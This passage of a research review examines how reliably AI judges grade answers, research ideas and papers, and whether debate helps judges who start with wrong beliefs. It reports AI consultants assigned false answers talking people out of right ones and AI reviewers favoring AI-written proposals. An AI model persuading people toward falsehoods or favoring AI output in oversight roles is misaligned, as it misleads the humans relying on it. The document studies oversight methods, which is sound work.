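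Average scores can hide errors and disagreements about individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three AI judges score 32 models. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at 0.72 on average. If every model gives the same popular wrong answers, a judge that accepts them raises all the models' averages and may leave the ranking unchanged.

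### Do any of these studies show a popularity tilt?

None of these comparisons separates out the conflict cases, so none can measure whether AI judges favor popular answers. The closest evidence comes from a follow-up in which Szymanski and colleagues had ten lay users in each field make the same comparisons as the experts. GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields. They suggest that models are trained mostly on the preferences of lay users.

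If each question counts once, GPT-4 agreed with lay users on 40 of 50 questions and with experts on 31. This fits the idea that AI judges favor what most people think, but the sample is small and the evidence of a difference is borderline. The paper reports a much more significant result ($p < 0.0001$), probably by treating every rater's answer as independent even though all the raters judged the same few questions.

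The shared preference may also have been about style. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, and lay users may have liked longer answers too, while the experts often preferred short, simple ones, particularly for anxious patients. The experts did object to some false claims that sound like popular beliefs. For example, one dietitian rejected an answer as misleading because carbohydrates alone don't necessarily increase a patient's risk. Szymanski and colleagues say that GPT-4 often overlooked inaccuracies the experts noticed, but they don't compare popular inaccuracies with obscure ones.

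In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on three of four criteria for summaries. On consistency, agreement with the experts was 0.65 for Gemma and −0.35, worse than chance, for the crowd workers. Judging summaries requires little specialist knowledge, though, so a judge might still agree more with lay people in medicine or law.

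A direct test would have experts write a textbook misconception and the correct specialist answer to each question, then ask AI judges to choose between them. No published study appears to have done this. The most similar material is in *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which pairs common myths, such as ostriches burying their heads in sand, with their corrections. But these are general knowledge, and the corrections are often nearly as well known as the myths. A judge could do well on them and still miss a correction that only specialists know.

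Corrections often contain words like "no" or "not", so a judge could recognize them without knowing the facts. To prevent this, the instructions for writing these pairs require false statements that include a negation but still assert the myth. A specialist test would have the same problem, and experts writing its pairs would need to take similar care with length, technical language and hedging. They would also have to write a matching obscure wrong answer to each question, as in the test described in the first section.

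The German medical data could provide an easier first test. They include five models' answers to each question, the physicians' labels and the verdicts of nine AI judges. Researchers could check whether judges accept a wrong answer more often when several of the five models gave it than when only one did. This would measure popularity among models rather than among people, and three of the five models come from Google, so they may share mistakes. Wrong answers given by several models may also be more plausible, so the analysis would have to control for plausibility.

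### Do experts make popular mistakes too?

One defense of AI judges is that experts also disagree with each other and believe popular errors. There is good evidence that experts disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders scored 15 beginners' law exams from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the answer's mean.

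An AI panel can agree with an expert panel more closely than a second human panel does. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), an AI panel's scores for clinical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the main expert panel's, compared with 0.44 for a second human panel. But the second human panel scored only 30 cases, while the AI panel scored 300.

A study with only one expert can't separate a judge's errors from ordinary disagreement between experts. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared three older open models with one human-rights lawyer on 30 documents. The highest kappa was 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71), but a second lawyer might not have agreed with the first any better.

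He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose a more informative comparison for software engineering in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They group items by how much the human raters agree, then compare the judge with a held-out human in each group. If a judge is often wrong where experts are nearly unanimous, expert disagreement does little to explain those errors.

There is much less evidence about whether experts share popular mistakes. In *ChemExplain*, at least five of the eight chemists chose the labeled answer on 94% of the 600 questions. On the other 36 or so, most of the chemists may have made the same mistake, but the label may also have been wrong or the question ambiguous. An answer key based on the experts' majority can't reveal mistakes that most of them share. Finding those mistakes requires outside evidence, such as a later test result that confirms a patient's diagnosis.

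Even if experts disagree as often as judges do, their errors may do less harm, because different experts' errors partly cancel when their grades are averaged. In the German law study, a single reviewer's grade had a reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.84 for the average of three. Running the same judge three times helps much less. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same machine-written solution repeatedly, its grades typically varied by only about 3.5 points, but they were on average 13.1 points from the reviewers' mean, so most of that gap would remain however many times the judge ran.

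## Judging research that is new

New research is the extreme case of a rare domain. In an established subject, somebody can usually write a reference answer, even if few people could, but a new result has none because nobody knew it before. A model's training data may contain nothing about the result and a lot about the prevailing view it contradicts, so a judge that compares work with its own answer will tend to compare it with that view.

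It is usually sensible to doubt a new result that contradicts what experts believe. If 100 manuscripts report such results and only 5 are right, a judge that rejects all of them is correct 95% of the time, but it also rejects the 5 that would have changed the field.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, describes how fast the work of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows with $n$. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because any method has to produce all $n^2$ entries of the product.

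Many researchers expected $\omega$, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described exponent two as the goal that mathematicians were approaching, and IFLScience reported that most experts thought it achievable. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the result and its background in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, $n^2$ is 1 million, $n^{9/4}$ is about 5.6 million and $n^3$ is 1 billion.

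Suppose a judge in early 2026 had to choose between two papers, one arguing that $\omega$ is 2 and the other that it is 9/4. A judge relying on common opinion would have chosen 2. Polling several judges would have helped little, since they had all learned from the same literature. Comparing the judge with experts would not have exposed the mistake either, because most experts would have made it too. This is a guess about how judges would have behaved, but researchers could test it on any model whose training data ends before the autumn of 2026.

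The published evidence gave a careful judge little reason to prefer 9/4. Upper bounds had been falling for decades, while the best lower bounds showed only that the work exceeds $n^2$ by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the exponent. On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable over the complex numbers. Three mathematicians then showed that the same kind of argument cannot give a lower exponent, but they did not rule out other methods.

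### What a proof checker can settle

The case for 9/4 rests on a proof that a computer can check. Lean, the proof checker OpenAI used, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from results already proved. Its result doesn't depend on how many people believe the conclusion or how familiar the argument sounds.

That matters here because the argument is hard to judge by reading it. The 111-page manuscript assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4, then uses that algorithm to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly. Eventually the network would fall below a minimum that companion papers establish, which is a contradiction. As Maier notes, the argument is long and new and depends on other new manuscripts.

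A reader of a Lean proof mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the question. The statement here is short. It describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, and it counts each operation as one unit. The output must equal the matrix product exactly, and the exponent is defined as the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach.

A formal statement can still be narrower than the paper it accompanies. The Lean statement leaves out the manuscript's coverage of algorithms that divide, and its explicit minimum of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for every $n$ of at least 2. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't improve the exponent over infinite fields. But a reviewer needs to know Strassen's result to judge how much the formal proof covers.

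Mathematicians also checked the October result in the traditional way, by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and others extended the result to every field. By October 27, Shpilka (2026) had explained the proof in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. This took less than four weeks, but few results attract so much expert attention.

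OpenAI has released far more mathematics than experts can check this way. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. The other roughly 400 still depend on human readers. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of these, all in algebraic geometry, the next day over a sign error. That is less than 1% of the manuscripts without proof code, but it includes only errors that someone found within a day.

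A proof checker can't assess whether a result is important or a question was worth asking, and it can't check an experiment or a clinical trial. In most of science, a judge has to rate ideas and papers by reading them.

### How judges rate research ideas

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) condensed 256,227 AI papers into a database that helps models propose research ideas, then used language models to judge the proposals. To check the judges, three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which of six systems had produced each one. Averaged over six criteria, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of a much smaller judge, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43.

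This comparison may flatter Astra. If 0.59 is its correlation with the average of the three experts, the fair comparison is how well a fourth expert would correlate with that average. Given the experts' agreement with one another, that would be about

$$\frac{0.57}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.57)/3}} \approx 0.67.$$

Soundness, or whether the core argument holds, was the hardest criterion for both experts and judges to agree on. It was also the only criterion on which Astra agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. This is unfortunate because a judge needs to assess soundness above all when an idea is unpopular but may be right.

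Soundness scores also depended on how fully the proposal explained the idea. When a model expanded short descriptions into detailed plans with the same core idea, the average soundness score for one group rose from 3.79 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while importance scores fell slightly. The longer plans could include new evidence, so some may have been sounder. Still, an idea that draws on an unfamiliar field usually needs more explanation, so a judge may underrate it when the description is short.

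*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found weaker agreement. It invited scientists with preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from open questions in the scientists' own papers. Across 25,139 sets of ratings, no prompted judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. The three judges were older and weaker than Astra, and the scientists knew far more about the questions than a judge could learn from a short summary.

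The judges' main failure was that they rarely used the ends of the scale. The authors rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle. Explicitly encouraging extreme scores increased the spread by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), another study of novelty ratings, also reports that models lean toward "medium", even though their reasoning often resembles that of human raters.

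A judge whose scores bunch in the middle underrates the most original ideas and overrates the least original ones. It can therefore mark down original work without preferring popular ideas. To show that a judge favors popular ideas, a study would have to find that it marks down original ideas more than equally good conventional ones.

Models' own expectations could lead them to favor popular answers. Few papers propose that an expected effect is absent, and Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested proposed this even less often than human authors. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had hypothesized that an effect was absent, none of the models did. A judge that compared such a hypothesis with its own would probably find that the two disagreed. However, the models in this study were proposing hypotheses rather than grading them.

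Judging novelty also requires knowing what others have already done. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes 26 comparisons between the authors' next version of an idea and a quick rewrite by a model without search tools. A judge that saw only the text found the rewrite more novel 19 times and the authors' version 3 times, with 4 ties. When the judge could also see earlier literature, it chose the rewrite 13 times and the authors' version 9 times. In a pilot, a text-only judge had treated an idea's own citations as evidence that it was unoriginal, so citing earlier work honestly can lower an idea's score.

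### Is agreement with experts the right standard?

Most of these comparisons treat the experts' ratings as correct. But experts can share a mistaken expectation, as most did about matrix multiplication, and they may also prefer familiar ideas.

In a survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Rating a hypothesis one point more probable was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.12 points for a one-point increase in novelty. This preference may be reasonable, since failed experiments are expensive, but it isn't a judgment of which new ideas are true.

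Grant reviewers show a similar preference. Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals 'being systematically rejected'* describes an experiment in which evaluators ranked 150 proposals. A proposal in an evaluator's own specialty dropped about 30 places on average, and highly novel proposals dropped by a similar amount. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites research on grant selection to argue that human and automated reviewers both have trouble recognizing exploratory work.

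A judge can learn these preferences from expert ratings. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, and the model predicted the scientists' choices better than other reviewers did. It is therefore useful for predicting what scientists will think of an idea, but it would also learn any mistakes they share.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, looked for ideas that researchers were unlikely to propose. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring concepts. They then trained one small model to estimate whether a set of concepts could plausibly appear together in a paper, and another to estimate whether any existing group of researchers has the background to combine them. They selected combinations that were plausible but that no such group seemed likely to propose.

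The team recruited 50 people with relevant graduate training to test a GPT-5.5 judge. Five of them compared the reports in each of 10 pairs of research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time (95% interval 54–80%), while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time.

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts agreed little more often than chance. Because they disagreed so often, even a judge that always sided with the majority of the five votes on each pair would have matched individual experts only 72–78% of the time. GPT-5.5 came close to that limit, but matching experts who barely agree with each other is weak evidence that it chose the better reports.

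GPT-5.5, the judge, didn't seem to penalize the unusual ideas. An automated system ran preliminary experiments on 10 ideas from each source, and GPT-5.5 ranked the resulting reports. Those on unusual ideas ranked highest on average, ahead of those on ideas selected by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample is small, and all the reports concerned language models, a subject that GPT-5.5 probably knows well. In another comparison, the unusual ideas won 55.6% of their matches, but the judge had instructions to favor ideas that departed from familiar approaches.

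The plausibility model did much worse on new combinations. The team trained a version on papers published before 2025, used it to rank about 1.14 million combinations of three concepts, and checked how many combinations from 2025 papers were in the top 10,000.

| Combinations in 2025 papers | Total | In the top 10,000 | Share found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts had appeared together before | 1,013 | 733 | 72 |
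| Concepts had never appeared together | 1,411 | 29 | 2 |

Even the 2% is more than twice what random ranking would give. Favoring combinations that existing researchers were unlikely to propose raised the number of new combinations found from 29 to 40, but lowered the total from 762 to 453. This small model is not a language-model judge, and we expect it to favor combinations it had seen in training. But any judge that measures plausibility by resemblance to past papers would have the same problem.

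### AI judges as peer reviewers

Machine-learning conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS publish many of their reviews, so researchers can compare AI and human reviewers on the same papers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. The model rated weaker papers higher than human reviewers had, and its ratings of stronger papers were closer to theirs. Its comments focused more on empirical rigor and technical implementation than the human reviews did, and less on novelty and clear presentation.

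*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 12 models on 898 papers, found that whether ratings are inflated depends on the model. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did. The most consistent difference in the models' criticisms concerned clarity rather than novelty, with nearly all of them complaining less often than people about unclear writing.

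Some of the apparent leniency toward weak papers may come from chance in the human ratings. The lowest-rated papers include some that drew unusually harsh reviewers, and a second group of people would probably rate those higher too. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) cites an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and reached different decisions on 25.9% of them. Such chance can't explain why Llama's ratings were higher on average across all papers, though.

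AI reviewers also have trouble identifying the best papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tests three models on 300 ICLR submissions. All three rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none separated papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, as the human ratings did. The models used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers, which could explain this result even if the models have no bias against unusual work.

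AI reviewers differ in how often they call work novel. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of their claims about novelty, while one AI reviewer did so in 83% and another in 41%.

The preference for model-written text described earlier extends to research proposals. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human-written and AI-written proposals similar scores, around 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT showed a similar gap. Neither favored proposals from its own company's model. In conference reviews, part of this kind of preference may be general leniency. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews' apparent preference for AI-assisted papers largely disappeared among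 accepted papers.

Human reviewers are known to favor high-status authors, but there is less evidence about AI reviewers. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate papers and then removed the authors' names. The correlation between its ratings and later citations changed by less than 0.04. This suggests that names had little effect overall, but a few famous authors could still have had a large advantage. A paper's topic and references can also reveal who wrote it. A direct test would give judges the same manuscript with a famous name, an unknown name and no name.

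### Did judges mark down papers that later proved important?

One study compares AI and human ratings with what later happened to the papers. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine open-weight models review conference papers and linked some of the papers to later citation records. One of their measures is the disruption index, which is usually defined as

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}.$$

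Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only the references. A value near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it cites, and a value near −1 means that they cite it along with that work.

| Later outcome | gpt-oss-120b | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
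| Correlation with citations after five years | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with disruption | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Chance of ranking a top-1% paper above another paper | 0.600 | 0.573 |

Both the model and the human reviewers gave lower scores to more disruptive papers, and the model did so more strongly. This is the closest available evidence that AI judges mark down field-changing work more than people do. The models also tended to favor papers that combined ideas in conventional ways (correlations of about 0.05 to 0.15), while human reviewers slightly favored unconventional combinations (−0.13).

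The evidence is thin, however. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores, and gpt-oss-120b had the strongest negative correlation of the nine models. A later test on the same set of papers included 339 matched pairs for this model. With a sample that size, each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.1, so chance could explain much of the difference between the model and human reviewers. Papers with short reference lists also tend to get higher disruption scores, because fewer later papers cite any of their references. The model may have marked papers down for citing little earlier work.

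The result for top-1% papers is hard to interpret because of how the team chose the sample. The sample included important papers that human reviewers had either recognized or missed, and less important papers they had rated highly. It left out the less important papers they had correctly rated low, which makes the reviewers look worse. The models may also have had an advantage, since their training data could include the papers' later reputations.

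The models' scores were closest to human scores on highly rated papers, but this doesn't show that they recognized good work. Their average scores ranged from about 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. A judge that gave every paper an 8 would also be close on the best papers and far off on the worst.

To study important papers that reviewers had missed, Rasool and colleagues collected 2,365 papers that machine-learning conferences had rejected and other venues later published. They trained a small model on human reviews, then rewarded it for giving accepted papers ratings that matched their later citations. Among the 1,000 most cited rejected papers, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers' ratings.

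The correlation reported for human reviewers is inconsistent with the averages in the same paper. Reviewers gave the most cited tenth of these papers an average of 5.3 and the least cited tenth 5.1, with no clear trend in between, which suggests a correlation closer to 0.1. The correlation is low partly because the sample contains only rejected papers, so it leaves out the important papers that reviewers recognized.

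The trained model still missed most of the important papers. Of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations, it rated about 20 at 7 or higher, while human reviewers had rated about 3 that highly. Removing the main text changed the model's correlation with citations by less than 0.04, so it seems to have relied mostly on titles and abstracts.

Training a judge to predict citations also rewards it for predicting which work will become popular, because citations reflect the size of a field and how fashionable a topic is, as well as the value of a result. In a field with only 20 active researchers, a correct and important paper might never reach 29 citations.

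## Debate when the judge starts with the wrong belief

A judge working alone may never come across the reason to accept an unfamiliar claim. Debate is meant to supply that reason. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, an informed opponent could expose an error that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

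Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. Most experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Real advisers are usually right more often than that, so the comparison may overstate debate's advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with people, many judging errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed to that evidence.

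### People who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that they expected few people to know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each subject has a true and a false general belief, plus ten narrower questions, each with a true answer that fits the true belief and a false answer that fits the false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also think that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when it actually banned them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers, in three turns each of up to 100 words. On this question, the copy defending the true answer pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976,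 and the other argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

The study included 507 people in five conditions. The main result comes from the 92 who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The low starting point of 41.3% is a product of the design. The researchers asked people about their general belief first and kept the two groups about equal in size. The 47 people with the true general belief answered 61.7% of the narrower questions correctly, and the 45 with the false one answered 20.0% correctly, so the average was

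$$\frac{47 \times 61.7 + 45 \times 20.0}{92} \approx 41.3\%.$$

A different mix of people would have had a higher or lower starting score. After the debate, the people with the false belief were right 44.4% of the time, still slightly worse than a coin flip. The overall score was 57.6%, or 53 right answers out of 92. That isn't clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing.

But people rarely switched from right answers to wrong ones after the debate, so they weren't just guessing. The next table converts the study's percentages into counts. The AI judges in the table had no induced beliefs, so they reached their wrong answers on their own.

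| Judge | Method | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 | 7 of 30 | 22 of 162 |
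| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4 | 84.8 | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9 | 96.0 | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8 | 91.3 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |

Consultancy and debate corrected similar shares of people's wrong answers (41% and 35%), but people switched away from 44% of their right answers under consultancy and only 11% under debate. So in this experiment, debate helped mainly by getting people who were already right to stick with their answers.

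### Did the AI judges really do worse?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't give weaker AI judges a comparable benefit. Of the five commercial models in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

But these models had few wrong answers to correct. Together they corrected 42 of 115 (37%), about the same share as people, and lost only 41 of 865 right answers (5%). If a judge with those rates had started at 41.3%, as people did, it would have finished at about

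$$0.413 \times 0.95 + 0.587 \times 0.37 \approx 61\%.$$

This comparison is rough, because the AI judges and the people probably missed different questions. Each judge also saw nearly every debate twice, with the arguments in a different order, so the wrong answers come from fewer questions than the counts suggest. Some answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, which no domain expert checked. Still, the small average gains don't show that AI judges are worse than people at recognizing a good argument against their own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, and Carro and colleagues suggest it may be too close in ability to the Claude model that was debating.

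Three small open models did much worse. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, though only Gemma's drop was significant. Much of this came from a tendency to favor whichever argument came first. After the debate, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42.4% when it came second.

### False beliefs given by instruction

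The researchers wanted AI judges that started out wrong as often as people did, so they gave them false beliefs. They mainly used a system prompt that stated a belief about the subject and told the model to respond "authentically from this perspective". This worked well, since judges with a false belief were right only 4–18% of the time before the debate.

| Judge with a false belief | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
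|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of 30 errors in its own beliefs but almost none in the beliefs it was assigned. The instructions may explain the difference. They told the judge to use only its assigned belief and the arguments, to ignore its general knowledge, and to change its mind only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When two debaters contradict each other about a fact, a judge following those instructions has little besides its assigned belief on which to base a decision. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

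They also tried changing the internal activations of the small open models to resemble those of a persona likely to hold the false belief. This comes closer than an instruction to giving the model a belief, but it had little effect on two of the three models, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, which still gave the true answer about 65% of the time before the debate.

A popular misconception learned in training is a different case, because the model's general knowledge supports the error. The subjects here don't test this well, because the models usually didn't share people's misconceptions. About half the people recruited held the false general beliefs, but the commercial models answered 85–93% of the questions correctly.

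### When a judge can check the argument

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate clearly helped some AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In debate, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judgment, while consultancy had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which made consultancy a stronger baseline than in most debate experiments.

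The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of only summarizing what the others argued.

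| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

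Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and neither held for the last two, so we can't tell which matters more. Five pairs are also a small sample for establishing a rule. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-122B pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

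The judge didn't need to know how to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, but it could test a critic's objection against the examples in the puzzle. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points, without making them reject many more right ones.

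Most questions in the study by Carro and colleagues concern isolated facts, such as whether a European fusion reactor produced 59 megajoules of energy. A judge has to either remember such a fact or trust the debater.

### Sources, personas and contested claims

Debaters can make a fact easier to check by citing sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o received reference sources and debated claims about COVID-19. The human judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 skeptics. Over 448 sessions, debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

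AI judges did at least as well. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate. It reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it personas based on the human judges, including their opinions about COVID-19, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the persona. These scores measure accuracy after the debate, not improvement, so they don't show how often a debate changed a judge's mind.

Despite their general views, the skeptics judged the specific claims almost as accurately as people with mainstream views. Before the debates, they answered 62.0% correctly, compared with 64.2% for the mainstream group. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the corresponding gap was 42 points. A persona with skeptical opinions may likewise let an AI judge use what it knows about a particular claim, whereas Carro and colleagues instructed the judge not to. This could explain much of the apparent disagreement between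 the two studies about AI judges.

Results for human judges are more consistent across studies than the headline findings suggest. Rahman and colleagues also found that debate mostly protects right answers. Among people who were at least 70% confident at the start, debate turned 13.1% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 26.7% for consultancy. Debate corrected 33.3% of the confident wrong answers and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people were wrong but less than 40% confident, debate corrected 61.5% of their answers. People who believe a popular misconception are likely to be confident in it, and debate corrected confident errors least often.

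Consultants arguing for the truth persuaded people who started out wrong to switch to the right answer 74.7% of the time, but those arguing for a falsehood also talked people out of a right answer 50.7% of the time. A judge that knew which consultant to trust wouldn't need an opponent to argue the other side.

### Trust in the adviser

A judge can also start with a belief about the adviser rather than the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" and asked them to evaluate its answers. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and an invented language called Lojban, so most participants didn't already know the answers.

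In one experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, 75% of which were right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have taken support for any part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its answer. They were right 73–74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%.

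This habit could be especially harmful in a conflict case, because a person who searches for a common misconception will probably find many pages that repeat it.

In the other experiment, 192 people discussed questions with a model, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. That half raised their odds on the model's preferred answer roughly threefold on average, while the other half raised theirs about fivefold. The people who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with both arguments and 69% without, which wasn't a significant difference, and the model alone scored 75%. Since most AI answers are right, seeing both sides can help on the conflict cases and hardly affect the average.

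### Judges who give way to the majority

Several judges can watch the same debate and then vote or discuss it. Carro and colleagues sorted their human judges into 72 groups of three after the fact. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it when votes were weighted by confidence, and from 43.1% to 62.5% when votes counted equally. The number of correct groups rose by 14 under both methods, so the improvement came from the debate, not the weighting. When people discussed a debate in a chat room afterward, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

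Discussion can suppress a right answer that only one judge holds. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, minority judges instead gave up right answers less often than wrong ones, at 18.7% versus 25.8% in panels of three and 11.1% versus 27.8% in panels of seven. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason for the reversal.

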